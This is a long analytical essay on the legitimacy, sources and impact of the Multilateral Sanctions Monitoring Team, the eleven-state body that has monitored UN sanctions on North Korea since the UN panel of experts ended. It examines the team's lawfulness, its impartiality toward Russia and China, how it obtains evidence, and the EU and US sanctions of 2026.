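North Korea and Russia say the team has no right to investigate anybody, and some of its supporters also doubt its legitimacy. Aaron Arnold, who sat on the UN panel from 2019 to 2021, welcomed the team as an important step but predicted that it "will ultimately suffer from legitimacy problems" (*New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy*, a Voice of America article from the week of the launch).

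Critics call the team illegitimate in three senses. Some mean that its eleven member governments break the law by monitoring the sanctions without a Council mandate. Others mean that the team is unfair to the countries and companies it names. Arnold meant that many governments would not find it credible. A report could meet one of these standards and fail another, for example by being lawful but biased, or fair but ignored by other governments.

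### Is it lawful?

North Korea began denouncing the team before the team had published anything. In February 2025, a week after the Steering Committee first met, a foreign ministry official called it an "illegal and criminal ghost group" and warned that hostile forces would pay a steep price, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea threatens 'resolute' action against multilateral sanctions monitoring group*. After the first report, the ministry said the team had "no legality in terms of existence and purpose" and had violated the principles of sovereign equality and non-interference, TRT World reported. In January 2026, when the United States was planning a briefing at UN headquarters, North Korea's UN mission complained that the team was "recklessly formed" outside the UN system, so the international community could not recognise it, Heejin Kim of Reuters reported.

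Besides insulting the team, its critics argue that it has no authority to monitor the sanctions. The Security Council imposed the sanctions, created a panel to monitor them and then did not renew the panel's mandate. In the critics' view, nobody but the Council has the authority to do that job.

The usual reply is that publishing information does not require authority. International law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids, and no rule forbids a government from publishing what it knows about breaches of a binding resolution. The UN Charter lets any member alert the Council to a situation that may endanger peace. Resolution 1874, which created the panel, also urged all states to give the 1718 Committee any information they had on how the sanctions were being implemented. Joshua Stanton, a lawyer who helped draft the American sanctions law on North Korea, told VOA that the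 resolutions giving states the authority to act remain in effect and that Russia and China cannot repeal them. He was talking about enforcing the sanctions, which needs a stronger legal basis than publishing a report.

The principle of non-interference does not help North Korea much either. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercion on matters a state may decide freely. A report does not coerce anyone, and North Korea may not freely decide to export missiles because, as a UN member, it must carry out the Council's decisions.

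In September 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry argued that its foreign relations "cannot be subject to interference or investigation of a third party" because they are based on treaties. But obligations under the UN Charter override other treaties, so this argument fails too. In the same statement, the ministry rejected the UN resolutions as illegitimate, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). That undermines North Korea's January complaint, because a government that rejects the sanctions is unlikely to accept a monitor just because the UN appointed it.

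A government that accepts the resolutions could still object in good faith to monitoring outside the UN. It would have a reasonable point about who ought to do the work, but it would have to identify a rule that the eleven member states are breaking, and it is hard to see which one.

One open legal question is whether the participating states obtained their information lawfully. Publishing a document that a government acquired unlawfully may be lawful, but that does not excuse the way it was acquired. Lawyers disagree about when spying on another state breaks international law. Outsiders cannot assess whether the states acted lawfully because the team hides most of its sources.

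The other question is what governments may do in response to a report. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, left open whether states not directly injured by a breach may retaliate with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, and scholars still disagree. Russia and China addressed a related issue in a 2016 joint declaration, arguing that sanctions states impose in addition to the Council's can undermine the Council's own. This is a serious argument against some uses of the team's findings, but not against publishing them.

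### Does it take over the Council's role?

Russia's objection is narrower than North Korea's. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, told a Council meeting on 30 April 2026 that the team had "no legitimate international authority" and that its outputs were "nothing more than manipulation and disinformation", according to Financial News' *Russia Urges Easing of UN Sanctions on North Korea* (2026). If he meant authority from the Council, he was right, and the eleven participating states do not claim otherwise. But lacking a mandate does not make the team's findings false, and Russia itself has confirmed one of the most important, the deployment of North Korean troops.

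Nebenzia also said that North Korea's part in the war "does not violate international obligations". Financial News paraphrases him as arguing that the country's sanctions violations were unrelated to maintaining international peace and security. The Council had decided the opposite in resolution 1718, where it called North Korea's nuclear test a clear threat to peace. Russia voted for that resolution and for the nine that followed.

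When the team was launched, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington criticised sanctions in general, telling VOA that sanctions and pressure would not resolve the issue and would only escalate tensions. Three months earlier, the G7, the EU and three other countries had accused China of helping North Korea evade sanctions, and China had answered that it strictly implements them. China therefore accepts, at least officially, that the resolutions bind it. It can argue that the 1718 Committee, rather than the team, should ask about North Korean workers in Chinese factories, but not that the question is irrelevant.

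The participating states reply that they are not trying to take the Council's place. They told the Council in a May 2025 letter that the team does not replace the panel, and in September 2026 they asked for the panel back. On the day Nebenzia spoke, the British representative described the team's reports in modest terms, welcoming them as part of "ongoing Member State efforts to fill the monitoring and implementation information gap" (UK government, *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, 2026).

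The eleven states risk little by asking for the panel's return, because Russia can veto it. In their September statement, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published, they do not promise to close the team if the panel comes back. But they want the panel back in its old form, which would again give a Russian and a Chinese expert the power to block findings. That would be an odd request if the eleven wanted to keep sanctions monitoring to themselves.

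The committee has also kept its powers. One speaker reminded the Council on 7 May 2025 that it "continues to oversee the sanctions regime", according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). It has not been very active, however. The Council did not agree on Greece as the committee's chair for 2025 until May of that year, and Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that the chair for 2026 was still vacant. Other sanctions committees also work without a monitor. Harvard Law School counted fourteen active UN sanctions committees in June 2024, and only ten had expert bodies. Governments are not expected to keep quiet about breaches of the sanctions that the other four oversee.

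A stronger version of the objection concerns the power of the participating states. The team has to interpret the resolutions to report a breach. For example, it reads them as a broad ban on military training and as a duty to freeze stolen cryptocurrency. Any government may interpret a resolution for its own purposes, and these readings do not legally bind anyone else. But the participating states include the United States, which issues the dollar, and several others with large financial markets.

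Katsuhisa Furukawa, a panel expert from 2011 to 2016, told VOA that even if governments outside the team refuse to cooperate, their banks will not be able to ignore its requests, because the United States, the EU or Japan could sanction them. He saw this as one of the team's strengths. A bank's home government might well see it as eleven foreign governments enforcing their own reading of the rules on its territory. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) warns that Western sanctions on third countries, based on the team's findings, could fuel anti-Western sentiment. The team has not taken any legal power from the Council, but it has considerable influence and answers only to its members for how it uses that influence.

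### Can eleven allies be fair?

North Korea also calls the team a "political tool" of the West. According to the Lowy Institute, its members are the G7 countries plus Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and South Korea. Seven of the eleven belong to NATO. All eleven support Ukraine against Russia, the main subject of the team's first report, and South Korea has never signed a peace treaty with the North. Expert bodies like the panel were supposed to be "impartial sources of information", as Harvard Law School puts it. The eleven states may report accurately, but they are not impartial in that sense.

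The panel's Russian and Chinese experts could challenge a finding or block it. If a Russian expert agreed to a finding against a Russian company, readers knew that someone with a motive to dispute the evidence had seen it and let it be published. The panel's method made false accusations less likely but omissions more likely. Readers had good reason to believe what the panel published, but they could not assume that nothing had happened when it reported nothing. The team can publish what the panel would have had to omit, but no hostile expert has tested its findings first.

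Having an expert on the UN panel did not win Russia over. 38 North points out that Moscow accused the panel of serving Western interests even while its expert served there. The panel's mixed membership was more useful for persuading governments such as Brazil's, which had no stake in the particular case.

George Lopez, the former panel expert, told VOA that the team could still earn legitimacy with "high-quality and transparent reports". The team has done better on quality than on transparency. When it attributes a claim to one unnamed participating state, sceptical readers have to trust the governments whose motives they doubt. Two errors in the first report also gave these readers some reason for suspicion, because both made the case against Russia look stronger. The figure of up to 9 million rounds was about twice what other sources support, and the team overstated how certain Conflict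 Armament Research was about some of the missiles.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report sometimes goes beyond what a sanctions monitor needs to establish. In the summary they sent to the Council, the team's eleven member states write that the arms trade helped Moscow increase its missile attacks on Ukrainian cities, including strikes on critical civilian infrastructure. This is probably true, and they understandably care about it. But a missile sale breaches the embargo however the buyer uses the missile, so a neutral monitor could have left this out.

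Fairness to the people and companies named is a separate matter, and the UN does not set a very high standard for it. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's implementation of a UN terrorism listing because the man concerned had not had a proper hearing. The Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such cases. But *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) explains that the Council continued to deny due process to the majority of those listed, who are under its other sanctions. These include the sanctions on North Korea.

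The team cannot put anyone on a sanctions list. If the EU sanctions a company because of a team report, the company can take the EU to court, which may well give it better protection than it would have had at the UN. A company that loses its bank account just because the team named it is worse off, since the team offers no appeal. The panel at least gave companies a chance to respond before publication.

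### Did the members pull their punches?

In April 2025, a month before the team's first report, 38 North predicted that members might "pull their punches" on China and Russia to protect trade or the Ukraine ceasefire talks.

The prediction was wrong about Russia. The team devoted its entire first report to Russia's dealings with North Korea and published it while those talks were under way. The eleven ambassadors then wrote to the Council about "flagrant violations" by both countries. In the third report, the team accuses the Russian government of creating a visa scheme to disguise workers as students, and presents a case in which Russia Post worked with a North Korean intelligence agency to bring workers to Russia.

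China is a less clear case. The team has certainly not avoided naming it. The second report lists Chinese banks, and the third states that most North Korean labourers abroad are in China and that it expects their number there to grow. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gives Russia far more attention in the third report than the headcounts would suggest:

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
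| Estimated North Korean workers | 20,000–70,000 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Length of the chapter | 12 pages | 24 pages |
| Case studies ("spotlights") in the contents list | 1 | 8 |

The summary's main findings also differ in wording. The one on China gives numbers of workers, whereas the one on Russia also says what the Russian government did to hide them. Softer treatment of China could explain these differences, but so could the drone factories, which make the Russian case more urgent. A lack of evidence on China is a less convincing explanation. Russian journalists and Ukrainian intelligence have uncovered a lot about the workers in Russia, but the Outlaw Ocean Project, a group of investigative journalists, also published a detailed account of North Koreans in Chinese seafood plants in The New Yorker in February 2024.

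The team's choice of themes raises a similar doubt. China is by far North Korea's largest trading partner, so a report on coal, seafood or textiles would mostly be about China. The team has not yet written one, though it may do so later. So far, 38 North's prediction seems wrong about whether the team would name China, but it may be right about how thoroughly the team would investigate China.

### What about breaches at home?

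The eleven participating governments can expose Russia more easily than they can expose one another. None of the main findings in the three reports is about a member's failure to apply the sanctions. Perhaps the members apply them well. They have stronger reasons to do so than most governments, and North Korea sells few weapons and sends few workers to countries that treat it as an enemy.

The UN panel did report on such governments occasionally. In March 2019, it recorded that South Korea had sent fuel to a joint liaison office in North Korea without notifying the 1718 Committee. South Korea wanted better relations with the North at the time and had not tried to profit from the fuel, so this was a minor matter compared with Russia's imports of missiles. But the panel included it because the resolution requires states to report all such deliveries. It is hard to imagine the team reporting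 on one of its own members in this way without that member's agreement.

The team does report on North Korea's helpers inside participating states. In its second report, it describes people in the United States and Japan who collect pay on behalf of North Korean IT workers. But these are private individuals whom the authorities in both countries want to catch, so the finding does not embarrass either government.

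The team's treatment of companies is more awkward. In its second report, the team says that it does not blame particular companies, several of which, including American ones, had contributed information. The disclaimer also covers the Chinese banks, but the team names them in a chapter on money laundering and the contributing firms in the acknowledgements. This difference may fairly reflect what each did, but a critic would also expect it from a team without a Chinese member.

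The third report has chapters on workers in China, Russia, Africa and Asia, but none on the markets where the goods those workers make are sold. Human Rights Watch has linked North Korean forced labour to supply chains in the EU, which includes four participating states. Buying such goods does not necessarily breach the resolutions, so the team may have considered the matter outside its task. But a report on European importers would be a good test of whether the team is willing to investigate its own side.

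### Who accepts the findings?

The team still had eleven members in October 2026, two years after its launch, although South Korea had hoped to attract countries from the Global South. Singapore, which Furukawa had mentioned as a possible member, has not joined.

Membership is a poor measure of acceptance, because governments can trust the team's work without joining. Latvia is not a member, but its ambassador told the Council that the team provides "verified and reliable information" (*Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes*). Latvia borders Russia and has its own reasons for wanting this evidence published. If such a committed supporter has not joined, other governments may also have stayed out for reasons unrelated to legitimacy, such as having little intelligence to contribute.

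The clearest sign of wider support came in late October 2026, when the EU joined the eleven states in a statement that highlighted the team's findings and promised continued monitoring of North Korea's breaches. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that the statement also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. Four of the EU's 27 members already belong to the team, so the EU's signature added at most 23 countries.

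That makes 34 states, compared with the fifty that criticised the end of the panel in May 2024. The comparison is rough, because the later statement may not have been open to everyone. The EU had also supported the earlier statement, so its signature on the later one shows that an existing supporter now endorses the team's work, not that the team has gained support in new parts of the world. North Korea replied that it was the United States and the West that were isolated. North Korea has few allies itself, but the absence of other signatories made this claim easier to make.

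The American briefing of January 2026 is weaker evidence of the team's legitimacy. It took place at UN headquarters, but member states can hold events there without the organisation's endorsement. Reuters did not report which governments were invited or attended. Even high attendance would not have shown that the audience was persuaded, because diplomats also go to briefings to hear what others are saying about their countries.

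The Council meeting of 30 April 2026 is more informative, because the governments that asked for it are known. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists eight: Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and South Korea. Five of these states participate in the team, and two others are European. Bahrain is the only non-aligned country among the eight. It hosts a large American naval base and presided over the meeting.

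The Council's three African members (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia) did not join the request, nor did Colombia, Panama or Pakistan. This does not mean that they opposed it, since Greece, an EU member that had chaired the 1718 Committee the year before, did not sign either. Security Council Report (2026) also recalls that other Council members strongly criticised Russia's veto of the panel. But a government may want the panel back without wanting eleven Western and allied states to do its work.

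The organisers' choice of speakers suggests that they knew this. The briefers were Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, and James Byrne, the head of the Open Source Centre, which had supplied evidence for the team's first report. Neither represented the team. A private researcher who can show satellite images of ships is probably more convincing to an undecided government than an official who cites an unnamed participating state.

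None of these endorsements came from an African or Southeast Asian government, although the third report is partly about workers in those regions. Arnold had expected the team to lack credibility with many states, especially those most likely to be involved in North Korea's evasion. 38 North made the same prediction for more practical reasons. It said neutral governments would see extra enforcement as a burden, have little interest in North Korea's weapons and not want to appear to side with the West against Russia and China. A Council mandate would address only the last of these concerns, and only partly, since many governments failed to report on their implementation of the sanctions even when the panel existed.

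The Lowy Institute recommends that Western countries build a broad coalition with developing countries, let other states suggest improvements and encourage them to share data. This could help with governments that distrust the team because they have no part in it. Giving these governments a real say would be harder for the team's eleven members, who chose to work outside the UN partly to avoid negotiating over each report.

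The mandate may also matter less than its defenders assume. Alastair Morgan, a former panel expert and British ambassador to North Korea, told VOA that the Council would not implement the team's recommendations, but added that it had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations for designations since 2018. 38 North expected multinational companies to be the most receptive audience, and they have little reason to care who appointed the monitor, because a company that risks losing access to the dollar will check the names in a report either way.

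## What access did monitoring lose and gain outside the UN?

The UN panel could question anyone but could not compel answers. In resolution 1874, the Security Council urged "all States, relevant United Nations bodies and other interested parties" to "cooperate fully" with the panel, especially by supplying any information they had on how governments were applying the sanctions.

The word "urged" in a Council resolution does not bind UN members. When the Council wants to bind them, it usually "decides" something, as it did with the arms embargo. A government that ignored the panel's letters therefore broke no binding duty, but it did ignore a request that all fifteen Council members, including Russia and China, had voted for.

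The panel's usual tool was the request for information, a written question to a government or company about a suspected breach. The experts might ask a port authority what a ship had unloaded, or a bank who owned an account. If no answer came, they could record that in their next report, but they had no other way to apply pressure. They could also travel to inspect evidence if the government concerned invited them. North Korea, which rejects the resolutions, was never likely to do so, but Panama did in 2013, after it stopped a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, with Cuban weapons hidden under sacks of sugar.

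### The trip to Ukraine

Three of the panel's experts travelled to Ukraine in April 2024, the last month of its mandate, and confirmed that the missile that had struck Kharkiv was North Korean. According to Reuters, they could not independently establish who had launched it or from where, and had to rely on Ukrainian data for its flight path. Ukraine could show them the wreckage, but they would have needed Russia's permission to visit a Russian launch site.

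The UN experts may not have needed their UN standing to get access to the wreckage. Ukraine wanted the world to know where the missile came from, and Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation with no mandate, had examined it three months earlier. UN standing mattered more afterwards, because Russia and China could not dismiss a finding by UN experts as easily as one from Ukraine or a British research group.

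The public gained less from the visit. The experts submitted their findings to the 1718 Committee in an incident report, but when the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team described the trip a year later, it cited the press for those findings. Five of the team's eleven members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea) sat on the committee in April 2024 and must have received the report, but presumably they did not feel free to publish a committee document. So UN access could produce good evidence that the public never saw in full.

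### What the team uses instead

The team's eleven governments have no Council request behind their questions, but they can draw on four kinds of source.

| Source | What it can show | Who can check it | What the supplier may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating states' intelligence | Events inside North Korea, Russia and China | Mostly other governments with similar intelligence | How it got the information; findings that would embarrass a friendly government |
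| Company data | Payments, computer intrusions, false job applications | Anyone, for transfers on a blockchain; otherwise the company that holds the account | Customers' names, its methods, its own mistakes |
| Research groups | Weapon parts, ship movements, workers' experiences | Other researchers, if the group publishes its measurements or images | Witnesses' names; some technical details |
| Public records and the press | Visas, reported oil deliveries, ship positions | Anyone | Whatever the government, crew or newspaper leaves out |

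Intelligence lets the team report on places whose governments will not cooperate. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) summarises what the team's third report adds about IT workers in China. Chinese police reportedly arrested one of them in April 2025 for allegedly stealing military secrets, and by July new groups had trouble entering the country. A North Korean company leased a building in the border city of Sinuiju, where its staff could use the Chinese internet without crossing the border. One participating state described an attempt to get Chinese residency permits for IT workers by passing them off as employees of a trading company.

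Outsiders can do very little to verify claims like these. A satellite image might show the building in Sinuiju, but not who works there or for whom. The team's broader judgements are even harder to check. In its second report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) writes that North Korea's cyber programme approaches those of China and Russia in sophistication, but the footnote cites only "MSMT Participating State information."

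The team's earnings estimate has a similar problem. The Korean-language Voice of America article *북한 해외 노동 고용 최대 10만1천 명, 책임 물어야* (조, 2026) reports that the team attributes most of what North Koreans abroad earned for their government in 2025 to IT workers. But even at the top of the team's wage range, the IT workers it had counted in China would account for at most 40 per cent of its lowest estimate of total earnings. The eleven governments may know of many more IT workers elsewhere, but readers can't check the claim without the calculation.

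Governments had grown reluctant to share such intelligence with the panel because its Russian and Chinese experts could keep it out of the reports. The new team has no Russian or Chinese experts, which removes that obstacle but also means that no outsider can insist on seeing more evidence before signing a finding.

### Companies and their accounts

Six companies contributed directly to the second report, and their data are easier to test. The annexes list bitcoin addresses controlled by a trader in Hong Kong, wallets of North Korea's First Credit Bank, and accounts at the payment company Payoneer used by a go-between in Argentina. Anyone can look up what passed through a bitcoin address, but only Payoneer and the authorities it answers to can find out who opened its accounts and where the money went.

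Tracing firms such as Chainalysis infer who controls a bitcoin address from payment patterns and other information. Because they sell the results, they have a commercial reason not to explain their methods completely. Security firms such as Mandiant earn money by protecting clients from the hackers they describe, so they have some interest in making the threat look serious. They would also lose credibility if they blamed the wrong country, so they are probably more careful about who carried out an attack than about how much it matters.

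Upwork's position is different because North Koreans look for work on platforms like the one it runs. It can describe how false applicants behave without disclosing how many it paid before noticing them. The team decided not to assess any company's compliance, so it had no reason to press for that number. This arrangement helps readers learn to spot false applicants, but it doesn't help regulators find out which platforms are careless.

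The panel could also ask companies for information, since the "other interested parties" in resolution 1874 included them. But a company may feel safer giving sensitive data to its own government and that government's allies than to a panel with a Russian member. If so, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has gained some access. The gain depends on the theme, because a security firm can advertise that it found a North Korean hacker in a client's network, while a builder who employs North Koreans has good reason to keep quiet. For its third report, on overseas labour, the team lists only governments and open sources.

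### Researchers and public records

Some research groups interview people whom the team and the panel could not easily have reached. Global Rights Compliance, a human rights foundation in The Hague, interviewed North Koreans on Russian building sites, who worked up to 364 days a year, according to Al Jazeera's *North Korea's Forced Labour Reaches Europe* (2026). Officials from the eleven governments could hardly have interviewed workers there, and the panel would have needed an invitation from Moscow. Greig reports that the foundation gave the workers' testimonies to the team.

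The foundation has to protect these workers because North Korea can punish them and their families, so other researchers cannot interview the same people again. No one can tell how closely the workers who agreed to talk resemble those who did not.

In late October 2026, six weeks after the team's third report, the foundation published an investigation that linked North Korean workers to two companies supporting Russia's arms industry. *Overseas North Korean workers linked to Russia's military supply chain* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the investigation also documented a network of Russian firms and individuals who disguise employment as education. This supports the team's account of the student visas, but the two reports are not wholly independent because the foundation had already supplied the team with testimony.

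The best public evidence on the visas comes from Russian records. 조 reports from the team's findings that more than 98 per cent of the visas Russia issued to North Koreans in 2025 were for study, and that Russia had officially issued them no work visas since 2020. The team's count of student visas almost matches The Insider's, so both probably come from the same official data and should be treated as one source. The data are credible because Russia had no reason to invent visas that incriminate it, but Russia could stop publishing the data at any time.

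The team also still uses UN records, such as the oil delivery reports behind its finding on the import cap. Governments must still file these reports despite the veto. The team's first report also cited the panel's last one, which was a useful starting point in 2025 but becomes less useful every year.

### What the governments answered

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team sent notices to 35 countries before its third report. These notices are the best available test of whether governments will deal with a monitor that has no Security Council mandate, but the results are incomplete. The team's background note does not give the number of governments that answered, supplied new information or refused. The printed replies do not show the response rate either, because the team left out those it did not consider new and substantive. A country without a printed reply may have sent a denial,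 promised to investigate or ignored the notice.

Laos did answer the team in July 2026. Its government confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans identified in the team's second report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and said that all of them had left by 2025. It denied that several companies named in the report existed, and said it had set up a national committee to investigate the IT workers and implement the UN rules. Greig, who reports the reply, describes it as a response to an "inquiry", which may have been the prenotification or a separate question.

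Satellite images and blockchain records would not have revealed when these people crossed the border. The answer was somewhat awkward for Laos, because the deadline for sending workers home was December 2019. In an annex to its second report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team places one group of IT workers in Laos from August 2022 to April 2025. If any of the 19 belonged to that group, Laos has in effect confirmed that they were there years after the deadline.

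The denial about the companies is harder to judge. The team and the government could both be right if a North Korean company operated in Laos without registering, or under another name. The team could also have made a mistake. An investigator with access to the company register and the addresses might settle this quickly, but neither the team nor the old panel could have demanded that access.

Despite the reply, 조 still includes Laos among the countries where the team believes North Koreans are working. This doesn't necessarily mean that the team disbelieved the Laotian government, since it counts every country that has had such workers since 2024 as a current host. But a government that answers honestly and remains on the list may see little benefit in having replied.

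North Korea gave the clearest public refusal, in the statement against third-party investigation that The Korea Times reported five days after publication. The team sent its notices to 35 other countries with North Korean workers in their jurisdictions, so the statement does not show how those countries responded. But it may discourage some of them from answering, because governments that want good relations with Pyongyang now know that it would regard an answer as helping an illegal investigation.

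### Did neutral governments stay away?

By July 2026, four governments outside the coalition (Argentina, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam) had taken steps the team considered meaningful after its second report. Three of them had political reasons to ignore the team, since Laos and Vietnam are one-party communist states with old ties to Pyongyang and Pakistan is close to China. 38 North's prediction that neutral governments would tend to ignore the team therefore looks too pessimistic.

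Four governments are still few, however, and a government can act on a report without helping to write one. A prosecutor, for example, may open a case based on the team's findings without sending the team anything. Greig describes answers to the team from only one of the four, Laos. The United States had sanctioned people and companies in Laos and Vietnam in March 2026, four months before Laos replied, so the Lao government may have been responding to pressure from Washington as much as to the team. 38 North expected fear of Western sanctions to make companies cooperate, and the same fear may lead some governments to cooperate too.

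The record on companies better fits the forecast that they would be more receptive, but the list of six well-known contributors is less impressive than it looks. Five of them sell security or tracing services, and publicising North Korean hackers is part of their business. Only Upwork might have to explain why it had dealt with North Koreans. The list includes no banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, though these have some of the most useful records. Some banks and exchanges may have helped without wanting to be named.

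The lack of a Council mandate probably matters less to such companies than to governments. Greig's article for The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mistakenly attributes the team's second report to the UN. One such mistake proves little, but an employer who learns from the article which applicants to check will check them regardless of who issued the report.

### Easier to publish, harder to obtain

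The team can publish evidence against Russian and Chinese companies and officials much more easily than the panel could, but this is more a gain in publication than in access. Governments already gave the panel satellite images and intelligence, companies could already answer its letters, and researchers would have examined the Kharkiv missile even if the eleven states had not formed the team. The team's new access consists mainly of intelligence that governments had been unwilling to entrust to the panel, and only those governments and the team know how much of it there is.

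Records held by other governments have become harder to obtain. Border crossings, company registers, customs files and seized cargo are often the best evidence of a breach, and the team can request this evidence only as a group of eleven foreign governments. How much access this has lost is uncertain, because the panel could not force governments to answer either. In its last year, the panel also worked under what George Lopez, a former member, described to USIP as "unprecedented pressure". Compared with that weakened panel, the team has probably lost less access than its critics assume.

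Monitoring more clearly lost the unpublished information that aid organisations in North Korea gave the panel. According to Lopez, the panel's evidence often contradicted Russia's claim that UN sanctions had created a humanitarian disaster. The team's members have therefore lost access to evidence that used to support their own position. The team has not yet devoted a report to the humanitarian effects of sanctions, and if it did, it would have to rely mainly on governments that want to keep them.

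Monitors could also lose access to seized cargo. A neutral government that found North Korean shells in a container could once invite UN experts to inspect them without appearing to take sides. It can still call in a participating state's embassy or a private laboratory, but it may prefer to keep the find secret if it does not want to offend Russia.

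## What have governments done with the reports?

The team's reports have contributed to some national sanctions and a few criminal investigations, but apparently to no action by the Security Council. At present, the eleven participating states can hope for little more than action by individual governments. Their September 2026 statement, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, asked governments to hold those responsible for breaches accountable, "including through domestic action".

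### One amended entry at the UN

The United States, the United Kingdom and France could propose every company in the team's reports for the UN sanctions list. But the 1718 Committee acts only by consensus, so Russia or China can block a listing, and many of the companies do business in those two countries. The committee appears to have made no designations since the panel closed in April 2024. It had already stopped acting on the panel's proposals in 2018, so the team's lack of a mandate is not the main reason.

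The committee did update one entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces the UN press release, which concerns the Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies, a North Korean business that builds statues and monuments abroad. The team's report on overseas labour, published eight weeks earlier, may have prompted the update, since Mansudae is on the list for exporting workers. The Mansudae entry names fifteen countries, and according to Greig, the team found workers in four of them (Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Mozambique and Zimbabwe).

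Mansudae has been on the list since August 2017, and the committee had already amended the entry once, in 2022. The press release gives no reason for the latest amendment and does not mention the team. The amendment only updated the details of a target that every state must already sanction, rather than adding a new one. It does show that the committee can still agree on something, even with Russia and China as members.

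### The sanctions of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, the EU added three people and four organisations to its own North Korea list, freezing their assets and banning the three people from travelling to the EU. One of them is Ri Song Jin, a North Korean missile researcher who allegedly went to Russia as a technician to help it use North Korean missiles, The Brussels Times reports. The EU also listed the Russian property developer Samolet and its chief executive, Anna Akinshina, over North Korean workers on building sites in Vladivostok. Paekyangsan Shipping, also listed, operates a ship that the EU says helped deliver refined oil from Russia. The others are Vladimir Sokolov, who runs the Russian holding company Black Horse and promoted industrial projects with North Korea; a Black Horse subsidiary called Golden Autumn Agroholding; and presumably Black Horse itself.

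These autonomous sanctions, imposed under the EU's own law, now cover 80 people and 25 entities. In May 2024, a month after the panel closed, they covered 77 people and 20 entities, according to COPE's *La UE sanciona a nueve individuos y entidades norcoreanas* (2024). Before October 2026, the list had therefore grown by only one entity in more than two years, net of any removals. These totals exclude some North Korean officials whom the EU sanctioned during that time under its separate Russia sanctions.

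Ten European countries outside the EU promised to apply the new listings too, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026). Most of them routinely follow EU foreign policy. Serbia's promise is the most surprising, because it has mostly refused to join the EU's sanctions on Russia and most of the targets of these listings are Russian.

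The American sanctions followed on 28 October, when the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced measures against eight North Koreans, two Russians and one entity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies the entity as the First Financial and Technical Development Center, which North Korea controls and runs from Russia. Six of the North Koreans are IT workers connected with the centre, and the other two lead separate groups of IT workers in Russia. The Russians, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov, allegedly converted cryptocurrency and other money for the North Koreans.

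The Treasury traced roughly $7 million to the two Russians together since 2024, and more than $750,000 in earnings to the six workers since 2025. These sums are small compared with the proceeds of the whole IT scheme, which CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* puts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The sanctions freeze the targets' property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. This will not hinder a programmer in Russia who already works under a false name, but it may lead a cryptocurrency exchange to refuse Obertas as a customer.

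Also on 28 October, the eleven participating states and the EU issued a joint statement in Washington. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* reports that they welcomed the new sanctions and appealed in particular to the Council's permanent members to apply the UN resolutions in full. According to Anews, they said the designations "build on" detailed reporting by the team. They said Australia had also imposed sanctions in October, but they described the American, Australian and EU targets together, under the headings of overseas workers, cyber activities and unlawful cooperation with Russia, so the statement does not make clear whom Australia listed.

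### Did the reports come first?

"Build on" could mean that officials found their targets in the team's reports, or only that the reports covered the same subjects. The governments that chose this phrase also want the team to look useful. A simple test is whether the team had named a person or company before a government sanctioned them.

| Target | Sanctions | Did the team publish the name first? | Other possible origin of the sanctions |
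|---|---|---|---|
| Network behind the North Korean accounts at MRB Bank | United States, September 2024 | No, it published eight months later | The Treasury's own investigation |
| Companies and people in Laos and Vietnam | United States, March 2026 | Yes, in October 2025 | American intelligence, which may also have given the team the names |
| Boykov and Obertas | United States, October 2026 | Not established | Earlier American sanctions on the firms they served |
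| Samolet and Akinshina | EU, October 2026 | Not established | Work by EU governments or journalists |

The team drew on earlier Treasury announcements for MRB Bank, as it had for the arms brokers in the first report. Publishing these names again may have alerted more governments to them, but it cannot have caused the American sanctions.

The sanctions of March 2026 are better evidence of the team's influence. Greig relays the team's account that it had already identified several of the sanctioned companies and people in Laos and Vietnam, who helped North Koreans open bank accounts and launder their pay. That order of events is consistent with the report having led to the sanctions. But the United States is a participating state, and the Treasury may have known the names before the team did, in which case the report and the sanctions both drew on the same American information.

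Boykov and Obertas have a more obvious connection to earlier sanctions. In *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, Greig (2026) explains that Boykov supported Alis, a North Korean company that the United States sanctioned in 2024, and that Obertas laundered money for Amnokgang, another North Korean company, which it sanctioned in March 2026. An investigator could have found both men by following the money from these companies, without reading anything by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's third report includes a case study of an IT worker cell in Russia whose members may include some of the people the Treasury listed six weeks later, but the Treasury is unlikely to have built its case in that time.

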